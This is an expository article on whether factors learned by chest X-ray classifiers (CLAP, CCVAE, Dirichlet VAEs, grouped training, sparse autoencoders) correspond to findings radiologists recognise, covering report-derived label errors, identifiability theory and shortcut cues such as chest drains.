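# Whether factors learned from chest X-rays without concept labels match clinical findings

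## Chest X-ray findings, disease labels and learned factors

A chest X-ray classifier is a model that scores a chest X-ray for each of several conditions, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Some classifiers first reduce the image to a small set of numbers, called factors, and then compute the scores from the factors alone, so that a doctor can see how much each factor contributed to a score. Nobody specifies beforehand what the factors should measure. The model learns them during training, and people then examine them and try to name them. The question is whether the factors match findings a radiologist would recognise on the X-ray, or something else that happens to predict the score.

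Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, trained a classifier of this kind on chest radiographs. A factor that people had named "lung shape" carried more weight in its predictions of lung infiltration than in its predictions of atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They thought this natural because infiltration involves dense material in the lungs. That is plausible, but dense material appears on a radiograph as whiteness inside the lung, while shape refers to the lung's outline. The factor may track something a radiologist would report, but it may also track how deeply the patient breathed in, or the build of patients who tend to receive the infiltration label.

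### What a radiologist reads off a film

Air lets X-rays through and looks dark on the film, while bone, fluid and soft tissue absorb them and look lighter. A reader checks the image region by region. *Chest X-ray Features in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patients in Nigeria*, for example, defines a normal film as one with a heart less than half as wide as the chest, translucent lungs with vessel markings that taper towards the edge, an aorta of normal size, a central windpipe, and clear costophrenic angles, the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs.

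A finding is something visible on the image that a radiologist would report, usually a departure from the normal appearance. A heart that is too wide is cardiomegaly. Fluid between the lung and the chest wall is a pleural effusion. An opacity is an area of increased density where the lung holds less air than it should. The Common Vein's *Opacity in the Lungs*, a page on a radiology teaching site, lists many possible causes, including consolidation (airspaces filled with material) and atelectasis. A pacemaker or a chest drain is also a finding, although it is not a disease.

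A radiologist can see consolidation on a chest X-ray, but pneumonia is a diagnosis, which a doctor makes by also considering the patient's fever, blood tests and history. Vaccine researchers need a rule that works from the film alone, and the World Health Organization's definitions provide one based on findings. According to *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, a film meets the pneumonia endpoint if it shows alveolar consolidation, or a pleural effusion together with consolidation or another infiltrate. This rule makes readings comparable between studies, although the infection itself is still not visible on the film.

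A disease label is a yes-or-no tag for a condition, attached to a whole image and usually extracted from the written report. The name is a little misleading, because label sets mix several kinds of thing, including findings such as "effusion" and "cardiomegaly" and diagnoses such as "pneumonia". In *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), pneumonia was included "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to represent images that suggested infection.

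"Infiltration", the label in the opening example, is harder to classify. Davidoff's reference entry on "infiltrate", *Finding*, notes that the Fleischner Society, a society for chest imaging, discourages the term because it conflates an observation on the film with a process in the tissue. The society's 2024 glossary, *Fleischner Society* by Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues, concentrates on clinically important terms and on those whose meaning may seem vague or ambiguous. When Rafferty and Rajan (2025) matched labels across datasets in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, they left infiltration out as too ambiguous. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) reviewed 50 images with the label. He could accept it in 66% of them if he allowed any plausible case, and in 36% if he applied a rule closer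 to clinical practice. He also held that pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration are rarely distinguishable without clinical information. A factor may therefore predict the infiltration label very well without corresponding to any single finding on the film.

### Three datasets and their labels

Most of the research rests on three public collections, each from a single American institution.

| Dataset | Source | Years | Images | Patients |
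|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 |

Programs extracted the labels for these images from reports that radiologists had written for other doctors. No radiologist labeled the images individually. These reports usually have a Findings section, which describes the image, and an Impression section, which summarizes the most important points.

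Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) began with eight labels in *ChestX-ray8* and later extended them to the fourteen of ChestX-ray14. Their software searches both sections of each report for disease names, then uses hand-written grammar rules to discard mentions that the radiologist negated or hedged. For example, "clear of" followed by three conditions counts as three negations. A report with no detected disease counts as normal. Infiltration is the most common abnormality in the resulting dataset, with 19,871 images.

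The CheXpert labels, created by Irvin and colleagues, preserve uncertainty in radiologists' reports. Their program finds each mention of fourteen observations in the Impression section, classifies it as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation. Observations that the radiologist did not mention stay blank. One sample report describes a diffuse pattern in the lungs that could come from infection or old scarring, rules out focal consolidation, and calls the outline of the heart and central chest unremarkable. The program labels this report positive for lung opacity, uncertain for pneumonia and negative for consolidation, but leaves cardiomegaly blank, although a reader would gather that the heart was not enlarged. Uncertain labels are common; in the training data, for example, the program marks consolidation as uncertain in 12.8% of studies and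 positive in 6.8%.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released the images in *MIMIC-CXR* together with the reports, which is why work that needs text so often uses that collection. A companion paper, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), added labels by applying the CheXpert and NegBio programs to the reports. Other researchers have since extended the label set to 26 categories and then to 40, according to *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025).

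Four measures of accuracy recur in this literature, for labels and for factors alike:

- Precision is the share of the cases marked positive that really are positive.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the truly positive cases that the method marks positive.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

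By these measures, the programs label reports accurately. On 900 reports that two annotators had marked up, Wang and colleagues' program had a precision and a recall of 94.4% over the fourteen labels. The programs still make mistakes, some of them odd. For example, Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that finds no consolidation to suggest pneumonia, but the image has a pneumonia label.

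But a program can extract a label correctly from a report and still mislabel the image. For cardiomegaly, Wang and colleagues measured 100% precision against human annotations of reports from another collection. When Oakden-Rayner looked at the ChestX-ray14 images themselves, he confirmed the label in 70% of cases under his permissive rule and 52% under his clinical one. He was the only reader and his sample was small, but the gap from 100% is large, and he attributes most of it to the reports.

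### What reports leave out

Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question. According to Oakden-Rayner, they may omit visible findings that are already known (a whole report may consist of "no change compared to previous") or that do not matter to the doctor who asked. The habit varies by finding. In the label counts of Johnson and colleagues, radiologists explicitly rule out a pneumothorax, air that has escaped into the space around the lung, in 18.6% of studies. They rule out atelectasis in 0.4% and affirm it in 19.8%. About three-quarters of the reports do not mention atelectasis, and researchers typically label unmentioned findings as negative before training.

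*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared image labels with report labels on 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and another radiologist labelled the Impression sections of the reports without seeing the images. In 101 of the 500 studies, the panel saw cardiomegaly but the report label was negative. One of these was an intensive-care film whose report discussed only a patch at the base of the left lung. The heart was enlarged, but that was of no clinical interest for such a patient. The average F1 between the two sets of labels over eight conditions was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how uncertain labels are counted. Agreement was highest for support devices, with an F1 of 0.86.

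Some of this disagreement arises because a finding may appear in the Findings section but not in the Impression. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, avoided this problem by checking both sections of CheXpert reports against two radiologists' readings. The reports still omitted 14 of 32 cases of cardiomegaly (44%), 21 of 55 of atelectasis (38%) and 16 of 142 of pleural effusion (11%). The samples are small, and a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it probable, which raises the omission rates. Omissions lower the count of positives, but most unmentioned findings were truly absent: of the 195 images whose reports did not mention cardiomegaly, 14 showed it.

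Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the omissions were random. They could tell omitted cases from reported ones for cardiomegaly, but not for effusion or atelectasis. A model trained on the labels may therefore learn to pick out the enlarged hearts that radiologists tend to report. To address this, they treat an unmentioned finding as unlabelled. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating reports, also separates "unmentioned" from "negative".

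Report labels can also be positive for findings that image reviewers don't see. In 65 of the 500 studies that Jain and colleagues examined, the report label was positive for pleural effusion but the panel saw none, often because the reporting radiologist had earlier films and mentioned a remaining trace. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes 1,000 studies, including 194 whose reports were labelled abnormal but in which the image reviewers found nothing wrong. Such errors matter because a factor's score depends on the reference standard chosen. If report labels are the standard, a factor that accurately tracks heart size will be scored as wrong on every enlarged heart that went unreported.

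### Factors and levels of supervision

A trained image model summarises a radiograph as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Single entries in an embedding seldom mean anything to a doctor. In *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) remark that automatically learned features often lack clinical interpretability. A factor is one number that a model computes from an image and uses to describe it, and that researchers hope will be meaningful. Researchers obtain factors either by building a model around a few of them from the start or by converting a finished embedding into factors.

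The obvious way to get meaningful units is to train a model to predict concept labels, each of which marks whether a particular finding is present. Expert concept labels are expensive, so the methods discussed here use whatever data is already available instead. The amount available varies a good deal.

A model trained only on images may learn, for example, to compress and rebuild each radiograph. Its factors can then describe anything that differs between radiographs, including the patient's size and the exposure.

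When a model is trained on images and disease labels, its factors must also help predict the labels. The factors therefore tend to capture disease and anything else correlated with the labels, including labelling errors. Taeb and colleagues used this level of supervision.

Training on images and report text exposes a model to radiologists' vocabulary. This is a form of weak supervision, which means training on indirect or imprecise information instead of expert labels for each finding. Training can also combine levels of supervision. For example, *CXR-LLaVA*, a model that writes reports, learned from 374,881 radiographs with labels and 217,699 with reports.

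In papers on this subject, concepts learned "without labels" were usually learned without concept labels but with disease labels or reports. Even the narrower claim of learning without concept labels depends on which disease labels were used. For example, a model trained on all fourteen labels of ChestX-ray14 has a label indicating whether each image shows cardiomegaly, so it would be less surprising if the model learned a factor for heart size.

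### Four meanings of "corresponds to a finding"

A claim that a factor corresponds to pleural effusion could mean any of the following, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

1. People can name the factor. They look at images on which it is high and images on which it is low, and they settle on "effusion". "Lung shape" got its name by inspection of this sort. A name is cheap, and people are good at finding one.

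2. The factor agrees with radiologists case by case. It is high on the images in which they see an effusion and low on the others. Precision, recall and AUROC measure this, and the result is only as good as the reference standard.

3. The factor responds to the right part of the image, here the fluid itself. Agreement does not guarantee this. Oakden-Rayner found chest drains in 80% of the correctly labelled pneumothorax images in his sample, so a factor that picked up the drain would agree with the pneumothorax label most of the time without registering any escaped air.

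4. Changing the factor changes that finding and no other. If one raises the factor and lets the model rebuild the image, fluid should collect around the lung while the heart and the ribs stay as they were. A factor can match the radiologists on every film and fail here, because effusions and enlarged hearts often occur in the same patients, and a single number may have come to stand for both.

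## Factors from variational autoencoders trained with disease labels

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a few random variables, its factors, and rebuilds the image from them. Researchers can change one factor of a radiograph, rebuild the image and see what changed, which makes the model a natural starting point for finding factors with a clinical meaning. However, training on images alone does not particularly favour factors that a radiologist would recognise. Disease labels supply some of the information needed to learn such factors, and how much they supply is partly a mathematical question.

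### From radiograph to factors and back

The model consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and gives a mean and a variance for each factor, so it describes the image by a spread of plausible values. The decoder takes values z sampled from those spreads and produces an image. Training adjusts both networks to increase the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

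E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well from the sampled factors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the encoder's output q(z | x) lies from the prior p(z). The prior is a distribution that the designer picks in advance, usually independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020) explain in *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs* that the whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model.

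The KL term discourages the encoder from storing details that barely improve the reconstructed image. A change in the patient's build alters thousands of pixels, while a small nodule alters only a few, so the model is likely to use a factor for build long before it uses one for the nodule.

To learn what a factor represents, researchers run a latent traversal. They encode a radiograph, take the mean of each factor, change one factor in small steps while holding the others fixed, and decode each step into an image. If only the heart widens across the images, they can name the factor "heart size". If the lungs also shorten and the shoulders drop, the factor matches no single finding, and a doctor learns little from being told that it strongly influenced a prediction.

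### Why images alone cannot fix the factors

Suppose that radiographs differ in only two ways, heart width z₁ and lung height z₂, and that these are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The factor u₁ is high for wide hearts in tall lungs, and u₂ is high for narrow hearts in tall lungs. Each has variance ½(1 + 1) = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original pair, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce the same radiographs. It is impossible to distinguish the two models from the images alone, however many there are, although a radiologist would report heart width and never u₁.

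Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of two or more independent factors, Gaussian or not, has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution. In each alternative, every new factor depends on every old one. A method that uses only images therefore cannot determine which set produced them.

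The task may still be possible in practice, because a network's design may happen to favour the factors people want, and real images may have structure that a method can use. Locatello and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of simple objects whose true factors they knew. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the true factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest.

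They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Settings that had scored best in one trial did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when the dataset and scoring rule stayed the same, and 54.9% of the time when both changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the work, reports that the scoring rules do not always agree. Nobody can compute such a score for chest radiographs, because nobody has a list of their true factors.

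A disease label can distinguish the original pair of factors from the rotated pair. Suppose that among patients with some disease, heart width has a variance of 4, lung height has a variance of 0.25, and the two are still independent. The rotated factors now have a covariance of ½(0.25 − 4) = −1.875 and a correlation of −0.88. If the model's prior requires factors to be independent within each label group, only the original pair still fits.

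However, the label helps only if the disease changes how much hearts vary, and by a different ratio from lungs. If the disease raises both variances to 4, the covariance of the rotated pair is ½(4 − 4) = 0 and the rotation fits as well as before. The rotation also still fits if the disease makes hearts wider on average but leaves both variances alone, because a shift in the mean doesn't affect covariance. The average enlargement one would expect from a label such as cardiomegaly is therefore not enough to separate the heart from the lungs in this way.

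### Core and style factors in CLAP

Taeb and colleagues built their classifier on this effect. They call it CLAP, for concept learning and prediction. It rests on an assumed account of how a radiograph comes about:

X = f\*(Z) + noise, with Z = (Z_c, Z_s)

Z_c given Y = y is Gaussian with mean μ_y and diagonal covariance D_y

Z_s is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance G, whatever the value of Y

Here X is the image and Y is the full set of disease labels, so each value y is one combination of yes and no answers. The distribution of the core factors Z_c depends on the labels, and because D_y is diagonal, these factors are independent of one another given the labels. The style factors Z_s may depend on one another but not on the labels. Taeb and colleagues give heart and lung shape as examples of core factors, and the patient's physiology and the scanner's peculiarities as examples of style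 factors.

Training maximises L_p + L_cl − λρ.

The prediction part, L_p, is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. Its encoder takes only the image as input, and the classifier predicts the labels from the core factors. Trained alone, this part can predict as well as possible even if the factors it learns are arbitrary linear mixtures of the true ones, because the classifier can adjust its weights to undo the mixing.

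L_cl, the concept-learning part, has its own encoder, which takes the image and the labels as input. L_cl uses the prior from the model above, with a separate mean and diagonal covariance for each value of y, so the variance argument applies to this part. It cannot make predictions because it needs the labels.

Taeb and colleagues join the two parts by giving them a shared decoder. Because the decoder determines which image each setting of the factors produces, two encoders trained with it must converge on the same factors. After training, they keep only the encoder that doesn't use labels.

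The penalty ρ counts the factors in use, and λ sets its strength. It treats a factor's influence on the image and its influence on the prediction as one group, so that a factor which helps the classifier must also change the rebuilt radiograph. Without the penalty, in a test on artificial images, the model used some factors for prediction and others for drawing, which would make the traversals useless as explanations. (In practice they replace the count with a sum of norms, which is easier to optimise.)

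Every experiment uses a linear classifier, which scores a disease by multiplying each factor by a weight and adding the results. The weight shows how much a factor matters across all patients, and the product of the weight and the factor shows how much that factor contributed to one patient's score.

The theorem is about identifiability, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine the factors apart from their order and scale. It assumes that the data follow the model without noise, that there are unlimited data, that training reaches the best possible value of the objective, and that the designer has allowed at least as many factors as there really are. The decoder must be continuous and never give the same image for two settings of the factors, and the best possible classifier must belong to the simple kind in use. Some pair of label values must also change the variance of every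 core factor, by a different ratio for each. A core factor whose variance never changed could blend into the style factors. Taeb and colleagues note that different pairs of label values may satisfy the variance condition for different factors. Under these assumptions, CLAP's core factors equal the true ones up to order and scale, and they predict the labels as well as the entire image could.

An earlier paper, *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), describes how constraining the distribution of the factors can make them identifiable when they would not be in a general model. According to Taeb and colleagues, that result requires at least 2k distinct label values for k factors, whereas two can be enough for theirs.

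Two label values are probably too few. One step of the proof assumes that any continuous, one-to-one map from Gaussian factors to Gaussian factors is linear, which leaves only rotations and rescalings to exclude. But a map that rotates each point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre is continuous, one-to-one and nonlinear, and it leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged. A second label value does not always exclude such maps. If two factors have variances of 1 and 1 under one label value and 4 and 9 under the other, the ratio of the two densities is constant along ellipses, and a suitable map can move points around each ellipse, farther on some ellipses than on others, without changing either distribution. Further label values leave less room for such maps. Fourteen chest labels have many combinations, so the stricter condition could hold there, but the guarantee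 is weaker than the theorem suggests.

CLAP does well on artificial images. Taeb and colleagues took three collections of rendered or photographed objects and invented labels using rules such as "large, and green, red or blue". CLAP predicted the labels with an accuracy above 0.99, and its traversals changed size, shape or colour one at a time. When they supplied only one label, CLAP separated these properties less well, as the theory predicts. These labels violate the assumed model, because the object's properties determine the label and are no longer independent once it is known. The method may therefore work even when the assumptions of its theorem don't hold, at least on simple images.

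They compared it there with the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). A SENN also learns its factors with an autoencoder and adds up weighted factors, but its weights vary slowly from one input to the next, and it illustrates each factor with the training images on which that factor is highest. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention the ruggedness and elongation of tissue in medical images as natural units of explanation, although their experiments were on handwritten digits, general benchmarks and criminal-risk scores. In the comparison, the example images for one SENN factor differed in colour, shape and camera angle, so a viewer could not tell what the factor was.

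### The assumptions applied to chest radiographs

CLAP's assumption that factors are independent given the labels is doubtful for chest findings. *BB-GCN* (2023) counted labels in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert and found many pairs that tend to occur together. That does not refute the assumption, because CLAP conditions on all the labels at once, and among patients who have both an effusion and an enlarged heart, neither label predicts the other. Differences in severity are a stronger objection, because a yes-or-no label does not record how much fluid there is or how large the heart has grown, and in heart failure the two tend to worsen together. Breathing causes a similar problem, since a deep breath lengthens the lungs and makes the heart look narrower whatever the labels are. The heart-shape and lung-shape factors that CLAP found are therefore unlikely to be independent given the labels.

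Age, sex and build are related to many diseases, and very sick patients are often X-rayed in bed, from the front, with a portable machine. Rasal, Kori and Glocker (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification*, treat it as well established that classifiers can pick up patterns tied to sex, race or how the image was made. Style factors are supposed to be unrelated to the labels, so if the patient's position is related to pneumonia, position is a core factor in CLAP's terms.

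CLAP counts a factor as "core" if its distribution varies with the disease label, even if the factor is not part of the disease. A chest drain meets this definition. Drains are rare among patients without a pneumothorax, so their presence hardly varies in that group, while some patients with a pneumothorax have one and others do not. The theorem requires this kind of change in variance. The drain also fits the assumed causal direction from disease to factor, because the pneumothorax is the reason for the drain. So even if CLAP recovered its core factors perfectly, they could include treatments, beds and scanners as well as findings. A later section covers the evidence that classifiers use devices as shortcuts.

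The condition that different factors never give the same image is also hard to accept in full. In *Learning disentangled representations for explainable chest X-ray classification using Dirichlet VAEs*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2023) point out that a chest X-ray is a flat projection in which tissues overlap and boundaries blur. Different processes in the lung can look alike on it, and when they do, no encoder can determine which was present.

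The variance condition conflicts with the use of a linear classifier. A factor z might have mean 0 in both groups, but variance 1 in healthy patients and 4 in sick ones. If the groups are equally common, the log-odds of disease are 0.375z² − 0.69, so very high and very low values both indicate disease, but a linear classifier can treat only one direction as worse. Whenever a label changes a Gaussian factor's variance, the best classifier contains a squared term, so the linear classifier in the experiments cannot be the optimal one that the theorem requires. Adding a squared term for each factor would keep much of the simplicity, but a doctor would then have to read two weights for every factor.

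The theorem therefore gives little reason to believe that CLAP finds the right factors on chest radiographs, so the evidence has to come from the experiment. None of this shows that CLAP finds the wrong factors.

### What CLAP found in ChestX-ray14

Taeb and colleagues trained CLAP on the images and fourteen labels of ChestX-ray14, with 10 core factors and 20 style factors. They used images of 64 × 64 pixels, so each pixel would cover more than 5 mm of a film 35 cm wide. At that resolution, large outlines remain visible, but a small nodule or the thin edge of a collapsed lung would almost disappear.

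The researchers found factors that captured large outlines. In the traversals, some core factors changed one region at a time, and the researchers gave these names such as "heart shape" and "lung shape". They describe the changes as very subtle, and they show prediction weights for only two of the labels, atelectasis and infiltration.

There is little evidence that the factors' names are correct. Taeb and colleagues chose the model's settings by looking at traversals on the training images and keeping the settings that looked best. They defend this by saying that they did not touch the test images and that a human expert would choose a model the same way. Both points are fair, but the procedure selects for factors that look separate and nameable, so we should expect the final factors to look that way. They thank one person for help in interpreting the chest images, but report no case-by-case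 comparison with radiologists' readings. They also acknowledge that in such applications only domain experts can judge whether a learned concept corresponds to a true one. Of the four meanings of correspondence, CLAP arguably meets the first, a name, and provides some pictures relevant to the fourth, the effect of changing a factor.

The accuracy was 0.903. This needs to be compared with the accuracy of a program that always answers "no", which would often be right because most of the labels are rare. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) gives totals for four of the labels among the 112,120 images, and Wang and colleagues give the total for infiltration.

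| Label | Images with the label | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 19,871 | 0.823 |
| Effusion | 13,317 | 0.881 |
| Atelectasis | 11,559 | 0.897 |
| Cardiomegaly | 2,776 | 0.975 |
| Pneumonia | 1,431 | 0.987 |

The average of the five is 0.913. *Deep Generative Classifiers for Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Chest X-ray Images* (2018) reports that 51,708 of the 112,120 images have at least one label, which gives a rough figure for all fourteen labels. If those images have k labels each on average, always answering "no" is right in a proportion 1 − 51,708k/(14 × 112,120) of cases, or about 1 − 0.033k. This is 0.967 when k is 1 and 0.934 when k is 2, and it drops to 0.903 only when k is nearly 3.

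These frequencies describe the whole collection, and the official test images may differ somewhat. Still, if CLAP's accuracy of 0.903 is an average over the fourteen labels, as it appears to be, it is no better than would be expected from a program that gives the same answer for every image. The factors may still be useful, since a model can rank patients well and have poor accuracy. AUROC would have shown whether they are, because a constant answer scores 0.5 on it.

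### CCVAE as a comparison

Taeb and colleagues also ran CCVAE, the "characteristic capturing" variational autoencoder developed by Joy and colleagues, on the same images. Its accuracy was 0.898, close to that of the other model. The two models differed in their traversals. In both of the CCVAE factors shown, the outlines of the heart and lungs changed together.

CCVAE instead gives each label its own block of one or more factors, and the classifier for that label uses only that block. Whatever helps to predict "pleural effusion" has to go into the effusion block, so the block has a name before training begins. If a disease changes how both the heart and the lungs look, one block should contain both changes. The heart and lungs changing together, which Taeb and colleagues count against CCVAE, may therefore be what the design intends, although it doesn't help a doctor who wants one finding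 per factor.

Naming a factor after its label can also be misleading, because the factor may include other features that occur with the labeled one. When Joy and colleagues trained CCVAE on photographs of faces, the "necktie" factor also captured whether the person wore a shirt or had a bare neck. Similarly, an effusion factor learned from chest radiographs might include the drain or the half-upright position of a patient in bed.

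Joy and colleagues also tested CCVAE on CheXpert. They varied the effusion and cardiomegaly factors in traversals, mapped which pixels varied for each of five labels, and judged that the variation was generally where one would expect. They also moved the label-related factors of one image into another and measured how much a separately trained classifier's output changed. With all the labels available, the average change in log-probability was 1.08, compared with 1.26 to 1.60 for three rival models. This is a useful test of whether the factors carry the label's information, but it relies on another classifier, which may have learned the same shortcuts.

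Their accuracies have the same weakness as CLAP's. CCVAE reached 0.826 on CheXpert with every training label and 0.809 with labels for only 0.4% of the images. Since 250 times as many labels raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, much of that accuracy seems likely to come from how common or rare each label is.

### Sparser factors with a Dirichlet prior

Harkness and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian prior with a Dirichlet distribution, under which an image's factors are positive shares that add up to one. They set its concentration parameter to 0.5, which favours a few large shares and many near zero. They hoped that describing each image with few factors would make those factors more meaningful.

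They sampled about 17,000 CheXpert images for each of four labels: no finding, lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices. The model had 1,024 factors, a hundred times as many as CLAP's core has. They first trained the autoencoder, then a separate logistic classifier for each label, and finally the autoencoder and classifiers together. For comparison, they trained a Gaussian version the same way.

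| Label | AUROC, Dirichlet prior | AUROC, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Lung opacity | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support devices | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The differences are about as large as the reported spread between runs, so the prior had little or no effect on prediction. Both models learned something about the labels, but neither was close to a strong classifier. The Dirichlet model got all four labels right on 38% of images and the Gaussian model on 37%.

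The traversals differed much more. For a given radiograph, Harkness and colleagues picked the factor with the strongest influence on the correct label and varied it. In the Dirichlet model, effusion traversals mostly changed the bottom of the lungs, around the costophrenic angles and the diaphragm, where fluid collects in an upright patient. Opacity traversals changed patches that looked like consolidation, and device traversals changed wires and tubes. In the Gaussian model, the changes spread over the whole image and looked similar across labels.

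The same pictures also revealed cues unrelated to the disease. Some traversals altered the writing on the film, the position of the shoulders, the patient's apparent sex, or devices that belonged to a different label. In one opacity case, the model seemed to have mistaken gas in the digestive system for an opacity low in the lung. Harkness and colleagues rightly present exposing such errors as an advantage of the method. But the errors also show that a factor chosen for its influence on the "lung opacity" label may not represent lung opacity.

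There are also reasons for caution about the favourable pictures. Harkness and colleagues left out images with more than one label, although a factor is most likely to stand for two findings at once in those cases. They chose the factor afresh for each radiograph, so the traversals do not show that any single factor represents effusion across patients. Since the shares must add up to one, changing one share while leaving the other 1,023 alone gives the decoder a kind of input it was not trained on. They themselves judged the images, and they left numerical measures of separation to future work. They also have no identifiability theorem to rely on.

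### Factors that recur from one training run to the next

Rasal and colleagues prioritized identifiability but used a different kind of model, an image network with a linear classifier on top and no decoder. They replaced the prior with groups defined by sex (male or female), by three racial categories, or by whether the radiograph was taken from front to back or from back to front. During training, they sampled images with the same disease label from different groups and added a loss that pulled their embeddings together. A second term kept the embeddings spread out, because the network could otherwise satisfy the first by giving every image the same embedding. They aimed to retain features the groups share, such as the fluid in an effusion, and discard those that distinguish the groups.

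They trained three standard network designs to distinguish either effusion or cardiomegaly from "no findings". The table gives the range of AUROC over the three designs. Each figure is the average of the best five of ten runs.

| Task | Training → test data | Ordinary training | Grouping by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | 0.906–0.913 | 0.931–0.934 |
| Effusion | MIMIC-CXR → MIMIC-CXR | 0.939–0.946 | 0.943–0.945 |
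| Cardiomegaly | MIMIC-CXR → MIMIC-CXR | 0.871–0.882 | 0.922–0.924 |
| Cardiomegaly | MIMIC-CXR → CheXpert | 0.852–0.859 | 0.911–0.912 |

Grouping by sex raised the scores for cardiomegaly in every combination of training and test data. For effusion, it helped the networks trained on CheXpert, especially when the test images came from MIMIC-CXR. It made little difference to the effusion networks trained on MIMIC-CXR with either test set, despite the claim of a consistent improvement. The scores are much higher than those of Harkness and colleagues, partly because the task is easier. It involves separating one condition from films without findings, with no third group. Some of the gain may also come from sampling the two classes equally often in the grouped training.

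Rasal and colleagues then trained each network from five random starts and compared the embeddings, which correlated at 0.99 to 1.0. These correlations measure consistency between training runs, not agreement with clinical findings, since a network that relied on chest drains in every run would score just as high.

Their definition of identifiability is also looser than CLAP's. It treats two embeddings as equivalent if one is an affine transformation of the other, so each number in one may be a weighted mixture of all the numbers in the other. The 45-degree rotation of heart width and lung height is one such transformation. So the theory may determine the information in the embedding as a whole, but not any single factor that one could compare with a finding.

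Rasal and colleagues plotted the embeddings' main direction of variation and measured how far apart the diseased and normal images lay along it. The separation was larger with grouping in almost every comparison. This shows that the label is easier to read from the embedding, but not which features of the radiograph produced the separation. Grouping can also remove only recorded differences, and they did not group by drains, pacemakers or hospital beds. They did not ask a radiologist to examine the factors, and without a decoder they had no traversals to show one.

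## Sparse features taken from pretrained X-ray models

A sparse autoencoder extracts factors, usually called features, from the embeddings of a pretrained image model. It leaves that model unchanged and needs no disease labels, so researchers can apply it to the strongest X-ray models available.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates an embedding

Each number in an embedding is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. A network with n neurons can represent far more than n concepts if it gives each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern of values across all the neurons. More than n directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap.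 The overlap does little harm if each image contains only a few of the concepts.

Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers but has to represent three findings, with these directions:

- pleural effusion: (1, 0)
- pacemaker: (0.6, 0.8)
- scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine: (−0.6, 0.8)

The second number is 0.8 for either a pacemaker alone or scoliosis alone, so nobody can interpret it by itself. A radiograph with an effusion of strength 2 and a pacemaker of strength 1 has the embedding 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

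A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such directions from a large collection of embeddings. For an embedding v, it computes

f = ReLU(W(v − b) + c)

v̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The first line is the encoder. It produces M activations, one for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. M is usually much larger than the number of neurons. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the embedding by adding up the features' directions d, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the following loss, averaged over the embeddings:

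‖v − v̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its strength. Designers fix the length of each direction at 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

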